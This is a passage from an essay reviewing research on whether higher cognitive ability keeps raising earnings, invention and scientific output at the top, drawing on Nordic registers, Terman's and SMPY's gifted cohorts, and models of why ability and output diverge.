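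*IQ & Income* acknowledges this point but argues that it can be taken too far. If scores above 115 greatly improved a man's chances of high pay, very able men should raise the average score among top earners. A plateau does limit how strongly the very highest salaries can depend on ability, but very able men could still earn much more on average than everyone else.

The better test is to sort men by score and look at their later earnings, which Terviö also did. Between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, the average earnings rank of Finnish men rose in almost a straight line, and above the 90th it rose slightly faster. In euros, the rise at the top was steeper still, as expected when a few salaries are very large.

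Swedish data sorted this way don't show a plateau either. *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review of research on ability and earnings, describes a Swedish analysis by Lindqvist and others in which earnings rose most steeply among men with the lowest scores and at similar rates across all the other groups. Higher scores therefore went with higher pay even in the range where Carrier might have expected no further gain, at least as far as a nine-point scale can show.

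The overlap between the most able and the best paid is nevertheless small. Finnish men in the top 1% of cognitive scores had wages in the national top 1% in only 11% of the years between the ages of 35 and 45. Even that figure may slightly overstate the overlap, because Terviö's score gives more weight to the parts of the test that best predict earnings. This would be expected if greater ability raises pay across the whole range of scores but many other things also affect pay.

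### Inventors

In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) linked European Patent Office data to the register records of 1.45 million Finns and found 9,844 inventors among them. About 1.2% of the men and 0.15% of the women had at least one patent, and the male inventors averaged 3.3 patents each.

For men born from 1961 onwards, the researchers could add scores from the army's visuospatial test, in which conscripts pick the missing piece of a pattern. They chose this test because schooling probably affects it less than it affects verbal or arithmetic scores. The share of inventors rose with the score across the whole range. According to Terviö's summary, about 7% of men with the highest score were inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median.

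This is the strongest evidence in the registers against Carrier's claim. A man with the highest score was more than seven times as likely to invent something as a man in the bottom half, and the likelihood showed no sign of levelling off as scores rose. Yet about 93% of the men with the highest score had no patent, so anyone who met a few of them could conclude that great ability doesn't lead to invention.

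Ability may not explain the whole gap in invention. Very able men are more likely to study engineering and to work for companies that file patents, so equally able men in other careers may have had no chance to appear in the data. Family background also matters. To estimate its effect, Aghion and colleagues used the fact that people who grew up near a university were more likely to get a degree. They estimated that, in families whose education depended on this distance, having a parent with a master's degree raised a son's chance of becoming an inventor by 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on the method. This is a large effect compared with the average chance for men, which is 1.2%. Results were similar in the group with test scores.

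A count of inventors also doesn't measure how much each one invents. The 7% figure would understate the ablest inventors' advantage if they produced more or better patents than other inventors, and overstate it if they produced fewer.

### Chief executives

Swedish conscripts also had an interview with a psychologist, who rated them from 1 to 9 on qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Economists call the result a non-cognitive score. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, compared both scores for about 1.3 million men, of whom some 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The averages for several groups were:

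| Group | Cognitive score | Non-cognitive score | Annual income (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.15 | 5.09 | 400,000 |
| Chief executives, small companies | 6.02 | 6.14 | 752,000 |
| Chief executives, large companies | 7.16 | 7.36 | 6,219,000 |
| Physicians | 7.49 | 6.37 | 834,000 |
| Engineers | 7.11 | 5.89 | 572,000 |
| Lawyers | 6.66 | 6.13 | 761,000 |
| Finance professionals | 6.32 | 6.21 | 1,071,000 |

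The heads of large companies were about as able as engineers and slightly less able than physicians, but earned many times as much. The median large-company chief executive scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and higher than 92% on the non-cognitive measure. When Adams and colleagues combined these two measures with height, the median executive was in the top 5%. More than 60,000 other men had a combination at least as good, but the sample contained only 148 heads of large companies, so nearly all of those men had to do other work.

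The table also suggests a possible reason for the plateau in ability among high earners. Engineers earned on average just under 600,000 kronor, the point where the Swedish curve flattens according to The Japan Times (2023). Finance professionals earned nearly twice as much as engineers but had clearly lower scores. If many of the men above that point work in finance or run small companies, the average score could stay flat even though abler men earn more within each profession. This is only a guess, and it would explain the difference from Finland and Norway only if the mix of high-paid jobs is different there.

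Among the chief executives, pay rose with cognitive ability in nearly a straight line. To test whether very high intelligence might be a handicap for an executive, Adams and colleagues split the men with a score of 9 into four groups, each representing about 1% of the population. A straight line still fitted the data well. The highest group would have IQs above about 135, so this result covers higher scores than most register studies do.

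Executives' pay rose only modestly with cognitive ability. Those 1 SD higher in ability earned about 13% more than others with the same non-cognitive score and height. Among men running companies of the same size, the difference was about 7%, which suggests that abler executives earn more partly because they run bigger companies. The three traits together accounted for about 9% of the variation in executives' pay and only a tenth of the gap in log pay between large-company executives and the general population.

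Adams and colleagues also looked for effects on the companies, which are closer to output than an executive's salary. They followed executives who moved between companies and estimated each one's effect on both. Higher cognitive ability was associated with slightly lower profitability. They suspected that struggling companies look harder for an able boss, so this is weak evidence that intelligence reduces profits. But the executives' traits explained only 2–3% of the differences between them in company policies and results, and there was no sign that abler executives ran more profitable companies.

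Non-cognitive scores mattered more than cognitive scores for becoming a chief executive. In a formula that predicts who gets such a job, Adams and colleagues gave non-cognitive ability a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. Finland measures personality differently, with 218 yes-or-no questions on traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. Terviö found that these scores rose with earnings up to the top 1%, in much the same pattern as cognitive scores. The two kinds of score had a correlation of 0.41, so the personality test doesn't just measure intelligence. Some men with very high cognitive scores have average or low non-cognitive scores, which may be one reason they don't reach the best-paid jobs.

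### Limits of the register data

Nearly all of these results are about men, because women did not have to take the tests. University of Amsterdam (2023) noted that the Swedish study was limited to men, to one country and to cognitive skills. Career breaks and discrimination could make the relation between ability and pay quite different for women.

The scores also distinguish poorly between men at the level where Carrier's claim is most interesting. On the nine-point scale, men with IQs of 127 and 160 both get a 9. In Finland the top group became more mixed over time, because test results improved while the score boundaries stayed the same. The average score rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 shortly before the army reset the scale in 1996. Finer scores help, but even the top 1% starts at an IQ of about 135, and most of the men in it are close to that boundary. The registers are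 therefore evidence against a plateau at an IQ of 115 or 125, but a plateau at 150 would be very hard to detect in them.

Pay can also differ from output, as in Swedish finance. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) used the same kind of conscript scores to ask whether pay in finance had soared because its workers had become more talented. They found no improvement in talent, on average or at the top, and concluded that finance workers were earning rising rents, meaning pay beyond what was needed to attract them.

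## Following people of exceptional ability

The Nordic test scores are too coarse at the top to show whether output keeps rising at the level Carrier had in mind. Psychologists have instead used hard tests to pick out exceptionally able children and, a few decades later, counted what those children had produced as adults.

Many writers believe that ability stops mattering above a threshold, most often an IQ of 120, according to Stewart-Williams in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, blame this belief on badly designed research. They think a proper study needs a hard enough test, a large sample, measures of accomplishment that few people reach, and enough years after the test for people to become experts before their accomplishments are counted.

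### Terman's Californian children

In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began selecting Californian schoolchildren with high IQs, whose careers he then followed and encouraged. His study eventually had 1,528 members. Hsu (2011), in *Earnings effects of personality, education and IQ*, gives the minimum IQ as 135, which about 1% of people reach.

The group did well by ordinary standards. About 27% of the men and 4% of the women earned doctorates, compared with only about 2% of Americans even today. But Terman had hoped for great scientists, and according to Nature (2016) he was disappointed that the group produced so few. Nautilus reports that the successful men in the group had similar IQs to the unsuccessful ones, and concludes that intelligence did not determine who succeeded.

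That conclusion doesn't follow, because everyone in the comparison had scored above the same high IQ cutoff. In the top 1% of a bell curve, the standard deviation of IQ is under 5 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. If IQ and success correlated at 0.30 in the whole population, range restriction would reduce the correlation to about 0.10 in such a group. The most successful fifth of the men would then have averaged little more than 1 IQ point above the least successful fifth, a difference Terman could hardly have noticed.

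### The two boys Terman turned away

The best-known story about the study is that two boys who scored too low to get in later won Nobel Prizes, while no member of Terman's group did. William Shockley, whose score Nature gives as 129, shared his prize for the transistor. Luis Alvarez, who was about ten when he took the test, won his in physics.

Critics have faulted Terman since the early 1990s for failing to identify future Nobel laureates. In *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists*, Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) argue that he missed them because laureates are very rare and he set a high IQ cutoff.

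Nobel Prizes in science are so rare that a large group of children with very high IQs would probably include no future winner, even if IQ mattered as much as anyone could reasonably claim. Suppose that one child in a million grows up to win one, and that every winner comes from the top 1% in IQ. The rate within the top 1% would then be one in 10,000, and a group of 1,528 such children would have roughly an 86% chance of including no future winner.

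The two rejections are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that only a tenth of future laureates score above 135 as children. Since only 1% of all children score that high, those children would be 11 times as likely to win as the rest. Yet two laureates picked at random would have an 81% chance of both having scored below the line. The story shows that nobody needs a childhood score of 135 to do great science, but it is compatible with a large advantage for those who have one.

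Shockley's score of 129 was still high enough to put him in the top 3%. With a typical measurement error of 5 points, a child whose true level was exactly 135 would score 129 or less about one time in nine.

The same reasoning applies to Hunter College Elementary School, a New York school for gifted children. A follow-up found that its former pupils were well educated and had high incomes, but that none had achieved anything on the scale of a Nobel Prize. The researchers wondered whether the school had harmed its pupils or whether IQ predicted little. In *Genius Revisited Revisited*, Gwern thinks the result is unsurprising, because the school was small and tested its pupils very young. Early scores predict adult ability imperfectly, so if the correlation were 0.7, children who averaged 145 on entry would average only about 132 as adults.

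### Earnings among Terman's subjects

Terman's records cover the members' working lives, so economists have used them to study why some earned more than others. In *Personality, IQ, and lifetime earnings*, Gensowski (2018) found the largest effects for three personality traits. Conscientious and extraverted people earned more, and agreeable people earned less. Hsu reported that in an early draft of this research, the most conscientious or extraverted men earned about 50% more than the least.

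The effects of personality on men's earnings did not fully develop until after age 30 and were largest between 40 and 60. They were also much larger for highly educated men. Conscientiousness raised earnings partly through education, because conscientious people got more of it and education paid well. *Personality, IQ, and Lifetime Earnings* (Gensowski, 2014), an earlier version of the study, reported that IQ also affected earnings through education, even in this high-ability group.

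Terman selected people on IQ and not on conscientiousness, so his group covered a narrow range of IQ and probably most of the range of personality. Gensowski's results therefore don't show that personality matters more than IQ in general, but they do show how much other traits can matter among people who are all very able. They also show that personality has its largest effect on pay at an age that many of the studies below don't reach, so some of those studies may measure outcomes too early.

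### Comparing people within the top 1%

Terman's study inspired the psychologist Julian Stanley, who founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) in the early 1970s. Ordinary tests were too easy to distinguish between the most able children, so Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American college entrance exam designed for 17-year-olds. SMPY could therefore rank people within the top 1%, which Terman never did well.

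Lubinski and Benbow, who now direct SMPY, divided more than 2,300 participants in the top 1% into quarters by their combined SAT scores. More than 25 years after the test, 13.2% of the top quarter had at least one patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter and about 1% of Americans. In the top quarter, 10.5% had incomes in the top 5% of the US population, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter. The top quarter were also more likely to earn doctorates and to publish in science and literature.

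With close to 600 people in each quarter, the gap in patents is far too large to be due to chance. The income figures are slightly odd, because people in the bottom quarter were no more likely than anyone else to have an income in the top 5%, despite being more able than 99% of the population. But they were only in their mid-thirties, and incomes usually peak later.

These results are about as close as anyone has come to directly testing Carrier's claim. If SMPY's participants had the same distribution of ability as the top 1% of a bell curve, the bottom quarter would have an average IQ of about 136 and the top quarter about 147. If Carrier's phrase "ten times smarter" means ten times rarer, it describes a gap of almost exactly that size. People in the top quarter were nearly three times as likely as those in the bottom quarter to have patented something.

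*Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) also concludes from SMPY's data that differences in ability keep mattering within the top 1%.

Access to better universities and jobs can't fully explain why people with high scores produce more patents and publications. A student with a better SAT score may get into a better university, stay on for a doctorate and end up in a laboratory where people file patents, all without being more inventive. But *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008) reports that, among 1,586 participants grouped by highest degree, the share with a patent or a scientific publication rose with the mathematics score they got by the age of 13. This was true of those with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike. Lubinski and Benbow say that similar results hold after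 allowing for the quality of the university.

The kind of ability also matters. SMPY gave 563 participants an extra test of spatial ability and followed them until age 48. Those who had taken out patents tended to be better at spatial than verbal reasoning, and those who had published in the humanities or social sciences tended to be the reverse. SAT scores explained 10.5% of the variation in the fields where people succeeded, and adding the spatial score raised this to 18%. Someone whose very high IQ rests mostly on verbal skill is therefore unlikely to become an inventor, and a count of patents will miss anything they write.

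### The top one in 10,000

SMPY also followed a much more select group of 320 people, 253 of them male, who had scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics or 630 in verbal reasoning before they turned 13. Either score put them in the top one in 10,000 for their age. Lubinski and Benbow estimate that nearly all of them had IQs of 160 or more, though any IQ that high is an extrapolation.

Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) surveyed the group in their early twenties, when they had mostly promise to report. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, looked at what they had done by about 38, using a later survey and online searches for jobs, awards, patents and papers. A separate talent search at Duke University had found 259 children by the same standard, and their results make a useful check on SMPY's:

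| | US population | SMPY (320 people) | Duke (259 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | about 2% | 44% | 37% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | far below 2% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | under 2% | 24% | 39% |
| Patent | about 1% | 15% | 9% |

Both groups did far better than the general population and better than the rest of the top 1%, about 23% of whom have doctorates.

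It is less clear whether the one-in-10,000 groups did better than the top quarter of the top 1%. That quarter had a patent rate of 13.2%, compared with 15% for the one-in-10,000 group at SMPY and 9% for the one at Duke, or about 12% for the two combined. Patent rates therefore show no visible gain from being rarer still, but I think this is weak evidence for a plateau at an IQ of 150.

The data show that output rises between roughly the top 1% and the top 0.1%, but they don't settle what happens beyond that. A few dozen inventors are too few to go on, and some people in the one-in-10,000 groups may also be in the top quarter. Those groups include people who qualified on verbal scores alone and were never likely to patent anything. The SAT also had too few hard questions to separate the highest scorers. The 21 people in the SMPY group with degrees in physics or astronomy had averaged 740 out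 of 800 in mathematics at age 12.

The group's output was very uneven. Kell and colleagues counted 2,749 awards and accomplishments, an average of 8.6 per person. One member put on 500 musical productions and three others made 100 software contributions each, so four people account for 29% of the total. Seven people received more than three-quarters of the group's research funding. Forty-nine of the 320 members held all 133 of the group's patents. Members' jobs included White House policy adviser and transplant surgeon, but also gunnery sergeant in the Marines and regional director of a chauffeur service.

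This count gives a short poem the same weight as a mathematical theorem, and online searches miss some accomplishments. Kell and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles are incomplete and offer the prestige of the employers and funders as a rough guide to quality.

### Did the studies create the success they measured?

The writer Erik Hoel has criticised *Who Rises to the Top?* because the researchers did more than observe the participants. According to a reader of Stewart-Williams's post who relayed the objection, 95% of the participants had some form of academic acceleration, such as skipping a grade or taking college courses early. Perhaps the extra schooling made them successful, and the test was only used to decide who got it.

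SMPY's directors can't dismiss this, because they believe in acceleration. Kell and colleagues reject the idea that such children will do well in any school system, and Lubinski and Benbow think that enough of the right teaching makes an exceptional career more likely. Comparing the group with the general population is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of ability alone. A 15% patent rate reflects ability, schooling, ambitious parents and the fact that four-fifths of the group were male.

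The comparison between quarters of the top 1% is more convincing. All the participants had come through the same kind of talent search, and the bottom quarter also knew they were gifted. Differences in schooling or family could still explain part of the gap if the top scorers got more help, but probably not all of it, because the pattern also appears among people with the same degree.

### Olympiad contestants

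Contest scores can also measure ability. In the yearly International Mathematical Olympiad, teams of secondary-school students attempt six very hard problems for a maximum of 42 points. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced former contestants' later research in mathematics. Contestants with higher scores later published more papers, and those papers drew more citations. Every contestant was already among the best young mathematicians in their country, so this is further evidence against a plateau, at least for mathematical talent. Points also reflect training, so they are a less pure measure of ability than SAT scores at age 12.

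Many strong contestants nevertheless left mathematics. They count as producing nothing in a study of mathematical papers, whatever they achieved in software or finance.

Where contestants grew up also mattered. Those from poorer countries produced less mathematics than contestants from rich countries who had scored the same number of points. Opportunity also affected what able women in the United States achieved. In Terman's group, 4% of the women earned doctorates, compared with 24% in SMPY's first two cohorts about fifty years later. The figure for men barely changed, from 27% to 28%. The women's figure rose because more of them had the chance to use their ability, not because women had become six times as able.

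### Scientists' IQs and their citations

Research on working scientists seems to be evidence against the idea that more ability helps at every level. In *Some Correlates of a Citation Measure of Productivity in Science*, Bayer and Folger (1966) compared biochemists' IQ scores with the number of citations to their work and found only a weak correlation. If the idea were right, the cleverest biochemists should presumably have had the most citations.

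Range restriction is part of the answer, since few people with average scores become biochemists. But it doesn't weaken a correlation much on its own in a case like this. How people get into science has a bigger effect.

Suppose that scientific output depends equally on ability and drive, plus a great deal of luck. Suppose also that in the whole population ability and drive are unrelated and ability correlates at 0.30 with output. If scientists are the 2% of people with the highest total of ability and drive, their average IQ would be about 126, with a fairly wide standard deviation of 11. By the usual formula for range restriction, the correlation between ability and output among them would fall to about 0.23, but it would actually be about 0.05.

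It falls so far because a scientist with an unremarkable IQ needed unusual drive to get in, while a brilliant one could get in with less. Among those admitted, lower ability therefore goes with higher drive, and their effects on output nearly cancel out. Yet by construction, any of these scientists would produce more if they were more able and just as driven.

We should therefore expect a weak correlation among scientists whether or not ability still matters once someone has a doctorate, so we can't tell from Bayer and Folger's result which is true. The result does give a university good reason not to hire biochemists by IQ.

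SMPY avoids most of this problem because it selected people on test scores alone, before they had careers. The problem still affects the comparison of people with the same degree, since someone with a modest score and a doctorate probably had more drive than most. That extra drive should have hidden some of the benefit of ability, but the benefit was still visible.

### Looking for the point where more ability stops helping

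Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested the threshold idea on the general population. They used long-running studies of representative samples in the United States and Britain, which measured ability in youth and later recorded education, work, health and social life. For each outcome they tested whether a curve fitted the data better than a straight line, as it should if the benefits of ability level off or turn into harm. They found no level above which more ability stopped helping, and no sign that it did harm.

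This is good evidence against a threshold at 120, because about 9% of a representative sample score above that. It is much weaker evidence about the higher scores that interested Carrier because, as in the validity studies, too few people score above 145 to detect a bend there. SMPY and the Olympiad provide better evidence for that range.

### Productive groups and unproductive members

All 563 people in the SMPY sample were in the top 1% of ability, but only 160 of them (28%) had a patent or at least one peer-reviewed publication by the age of 48. Even in the top quarter of the top 1%, about 87% had no patent.

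Most inventors are not in the top 1%. If about 9% of the top 1% hold a patent (midway between the rates for SMPY's top and bottom quarters), compared with 1% of the whole population, then the top 1% supply about 9% of all inventors. That is nine times their share of the population, but the other 91% of inventors have lower scores.

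## Why ability and output come apart in people

Even if more ability always helps, most inventors may come from outside the top 1% in ability, and most people in the top 1% may never invent anything. This only requires the correlation between ability and invention to be well below 1.

Consider someone who is one in 1,000 in ability, which means 3.09 SD above the mean, or an IQ of 146. That person's expected performance, in SDs, is 3.09 times the correlation between ability and performance. The same sum works in reverse for someone who is one in 1,000 in performance. With the three estimates of the correlation at work, the results are:

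| Correlation | Expected performance at an IQ of 146 | Chance that this person is a one-in-1,000 performer | Average IQ of people at the one-in-1,000 mark in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 75th percentile | 0.7% | 110 |
| 0.31 | 83rd percentile | 1.2% | 114 |
| 0.51 | 94th percentile | 3.9% | 124 |

On the middle estimate, a typical person with an IQ of 146 performs better than 83% of people in the same job. People who outperform 999 in every 1,000 have an average IQ of 114, which about one person in six exceeds.

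A person picked at random has a 0.1% chance of outstanding performance. An IQ of 146 makes it 7 times as likely at the lowest correlation and 39 times as likely at the highest, though the chance is small in every row. The top scorer is seldom the top producer, but is more likely to be than anyone else.

The table assumes that ability and performance are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve, the relationship between them is linear, and performance varies by the same amount at every level of ability. It also assumes that the workers in the job form a single population with the same spread of IQ as everyone else.

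In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, Gwern simulated how often the same person comes first on two measures. With a correlation of 0.25, this happens 18% of the time in a group of 10 and 11% of the time in a group of 20. For an even chance in a group of 100, the correlation would have to be about 0.91, far higher than any psychologists find between ability and performance. Gwern warns that if the person with the most of a trait isn't the most successful, we shouldn't conclude that the trait doesn't matter, since a large enough group will show this pattern at almost any correlation.

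In the simulated figures, the boost from a correlation grows with the size of the group, although Gwern writes that it fades. By chance alone, the same person would come first on both measures 10% of the time in a group of 10 and 5% of the time in a group of 20. With the correlation, this happened 1.8 times as often as it would by chance in the group of 10, and 2.2 times as often in the group of 20.

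The smartest people may not be the most successful, and the same is true of people who excel in other traits. The tennis players with the fastest serves aren't the best players, and thousands of American men are taller than the average professional basketball player but don't play professionally. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, guesses that extreme traits commonly have hidden drawbacks, but doubts that these can explain a pattern that turns up almost everywhere.

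Lewis offers a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated and have no drawbacks. For every 10 people who are 4 SD above the mean in intelligence, there are around 500 at 3 SD. By Gwern's method, the most conscientious of the 10 should be about 1.5 SD above the mean on that trait, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3 SD. Adding the two traits gives these people totals of 5.5 and 6, respectively. The richest person will probably come from the larger group, although the smarter group is richer on average.

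### When output is a product

Lewis's model adds the traits together. William Shockley, one of the two boys Terman turned away, thought scientific output worked more like multiplication. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they run a mile or talk, so he looked for how moderate differences between people could produce such large differences in output.

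One of his suggestions was that a scientist has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* gives his list. The scientist must think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, and profit from criticism. Then the scientist needs the determination to submit the paper and the persistence to make the changes a journal asks for. If *p*₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, *p*₂ the second and so on, then:

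rate of publication ∝ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈

If a scientist's output is the product of their abilities at the eight steps, someone who is 50% better than average at every step publishes 1.5⁸ times as much as average, or about 26 times. Someone who is twice as good at thinking of problems, and average at the rest, publishes only twice as much. A scientist who almost never submits anything publishes almost nothing, however good their ideas are. If output depended instead on the average of the eight abilities, being 50% better at everything would raise output by only 50%, and doubling one ability would raise it by 12.5%.

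The model explains how a brilliant person can produce very little, but intelligence still matters in it. If greater intelligence makes someone 20% better at five of the eight steps, their output rises by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. The last two steps probably depend more on temperament, and in this model they count as much as having ideas. The blog post mentions a university official who said the researcher with the most grants on campus had also had the most rejections. Commenters added that scientists can compensate for a weak step by working with someone who is good at it.

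Shockley's data can also be explained with three factors instead of eight. In *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, Zener (1968) fitted the same data with a simpler model in which each factor is equally likely to take any value from zero to some maximum. The average of each factor is half its maximum, so with *n* independent factors the highest possible output is 2ⁿ times the average. At the Los Alamos laboratory, 161 men published 258 papers in four years, or 1.6 each. With three factors, the maximum would be eight times that, about 13 papers, and the three-factor curve closely matched the actual distribution. Under this model, the most productive tenth of scientists write about 38% of the papers.

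Zener was pleased that the fit gave three factors, because he had told students for years that research demands curiosity, the ability to learn and intellectual vigour. But a good fit doesn't show what the factors are, and a different assumption about how each one varies would give a different number of factors.

### How unequal output is

Alfred Lotka had described a similar inequality in 1926. He counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two and about one had ten.

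O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that performance is similarly unequal in many other kinds of work. They collected 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that individual performance usually follows a power law rather than a bell curve. In a power law, such as Lotka's, a few people account for much of the total.

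Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme skew may come from how O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance, and listed seven criteria that a suitable measure must meet. An award count, for example, could mislead because it gives nearly everyone zero, including people who were almost good enough to win. A count of papers per author could also mislead, because it leaves out scientists who published nothing and covers careers of very different lengths.

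The critics are probably right about most jobs. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch estimated that the standard deviation of output in complex jobs was 48% of the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker at the 99th percentile would produce about twice the average, not fifty times. But Carrier's claim was about discovery and invention, where the evidence for skewed output is much better.

Skewed output also makes high ability more valuable. Suppose the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, with a spread that puts the top 1% at ten times the median or more, and ability correlates at 0.31 with this logarithm. A typical person with an IQ of 146 would still be at the 83rd percentile, but people with that IQ would produce, on average, about 2.5 times as much as the average person. In a complex job with the ordinary spread of output, they would produce about 1.5 times as much.

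Salaries are much less skewed than output. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* summarizes Shockley's argument that the best researcher in a laboratory may produce ten times as much as the average researcher but earn 50–100% more. If this is still roughly true, income records such as the Nordic registers understate what the most productive scientists contribute.

### Character, judgement and choice of work

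A correlation of 0.31 means that ability accounts for about 10% of the differences in rated performance (0.31²). Employers can predict more if they know more about the applicant. Sackett and colleagues calculated the correlation with rated performance for every possible combination of five predictors: ability tests, conscientiousness, life history, structured interviews and integrity tests. The average was 0.47, which still leaves about 78% of the differences unexplained.

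The differences in output that intelligence doesn't explain come partly from people's character and choices, partly from the limits of the brain and body, and partly from other people and luck. A designer of machines could change some of these factors but not others.

Conscientiousness is the best-studied character trait. In *A century of research on conscientiousness at work*, Wilmot and Ones (2019) combined 92 meta-analyses covering more than 1.1 million people. They found an average correlation of 0.20 between conscientiousness and a wide range of work outcomes, with weaker effects in highly complex jobs. If the correlation with performance is also about 0.20, and conscientiousness is unrelated to ability, then ability and conscientiousness together would account for about 14% of the differences in performance. Conscientiousness alone therefore can't explain most of the gap between ability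 and output.

Differences in judgement may also help explain the gap between ability and output. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that IQ tests miss much of what people need to think and act rationally. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many well-known errors were unrelated to students' test scores. One was the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because of what has already been put into it. This could make researchers less productive. A commenter on the post about Shockley suggested adding to his list of hurdles the ability to recognise that a promising line of work won't succeed and to drop it.

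People also make the error of judging evidence by whether it favours their own side. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) describes an experiment in which about 78% of American students would ban a dangerous German car from American roads, but only about 51% thought Germany should ban an equally dangerous American car. The more intelligent students were no less biased than the others.

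These results are only limited evidence against IQ tests. The subjects were university students, whose narrow range of ability may hide part of any correlation. Stanovich and West also found that more able students avoided some other errors, such as judging an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable. People with high scores are evidently less prone to some kinds of bad judgement, but a scientist with a high score can still spend ten years on a bad idea.

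People also choose what to apply their ability to, as the Olympiad contestants did when they left mathematics, but the choice is not always free. In 1960, 94% of American doctors and lawyers were white men, and by 2010 that had fallen to 62%. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst, Jones and colleagues, 2019) estimates that 20–40% of the growth in market output per person over those fifty years came from a better match between people's talents and their occupations. The estimate depends on an economic model, because nobody can observe what a woman who became a secretary in 1960 would have achieved as a surgeon. But if it is roughly right, an economy can get much more output from the same ability by letting people into jobs that suit their talents.

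### Fatigue and illness

The brain and body limit how long anyone can work well. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2015) analysed records of British munitions workers, most of them women, from the First World War. Their output rose in proportion to their hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and those who worked 70 hours produced little more than those who worked 56.

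Munitions work was repetitive and physically tiring, so the limit on productive hours may be quite different for a mathematician. Below the point where fatigue sets in, working 48 hours instead of 40 would raise output by 20%, which is more than the 15% that one standard deviation of extra ability adds in a complex job if ability and performance correlate at 0.31.

Illness reduces output even among people who come to work. Stewart, Ricci, Hahn and colleagues (2003), in *Cost of Lost Productive Work Time Among US Workers With Depression*, found that workers with depression lost 5.6 hours of productive time a week to ill health, compared with an expected 1.5 hours for workers without it. About four-fifths of the cost came from working less effectively rather than from absence. The workers estimated these hours themselves, but the difference of about four hours is a tenth of an ordinary working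 week.

If very intelligent people were unusually prone to mental illness, the illness could cancel some of the benefit of their ability. In *High intelligence: A risk factor for psychological and physiological overexcitabilities*, Karpinski, Kinase Kolb, Tetreault and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test. About 27% said they had been diagnosed with a mood disorder, compared with roughly 10% of Americans.

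Most people who qualify for Mensa, a club for the intelligent, never join. Suppose that 10% of those who qualify have a mood disorder, the same as in the general population, but that these people are three times as likely to join as the rest, perhaps because they are lonelier. They would then make up 25% of the members, nearly the figure in the survey, even if intelligence and mood disorders were unrelated.

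Williams, Peyre, Labouret and colleagues (2023), in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders*, avoided this problem by using the UK Biobank, a health study that recruited people regardless of their intelligence. Among about 260,000 participants, those more than 2 SD above the mean in ability had odds of general anxiety and of post-traumatic stress disorder about a third lower than people of average ability. The two groups did not clearly differ in other disorders, including depression. The high-ability group had more allergies, as did the Mensa members.

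The Biobank study's volunteers are healthier than the British population, and its ability tests were short, so we can't learn much from it about people with IQs of 150. But it is far better evidence than a survey of one society's members. Depression doesn't seem to explain why brilliant people in general don't produce more, though it may well explain why a particular brilliant person produces little.

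### Being understood

Much work is worthless until someone else accepts it, so output also depends on the audience. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can super smart leaders suffer from too much of a good thing?*, tested the intelligence of mid-level managers in multinational companies and asked the people around them to rate their leadership. The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

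In 1985, Simonton had predicted a peak near this point. He theorized that people follow someone more intelligent than themselves only as long as they can understand that person's proposals, and he put the best level of intelligence for a leader at about 1.2 SD above the group's average. On this account, the peak depends on the group as much as on the leader, so a manager whose proposals confuse a sales team might do very well in charge of physicists.

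Here, unlike in most of the evidence in this area, more ability seems to make something worse. But the measure was how people saw their managers, not what the managers' teams produced. The downward part of the curve is also the least certain, because relatively few managers score far above 120. Among the Swedish chief executives, pay kept rising with ability even among the highest scorers.

### Luck and cumulative advantage

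Commenters on the post about Shockley raised another explanation for skewed output, which can arise without differences in talent. A scientist who has an early success gets money, students and attention, which make the next success more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect in 1968, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that those who have will get more.

Early luck can create large gaps between equally able scientists. In a simple model, two such scientists start with one grant each, and each one's chance of winning the next grant equals their share of the grants so far. After many rounds, every possible split between them is about equally likely. Half the time, one has at least three times as many grants as the other, and an observer would naturally conclude that the winner was the better scientist.

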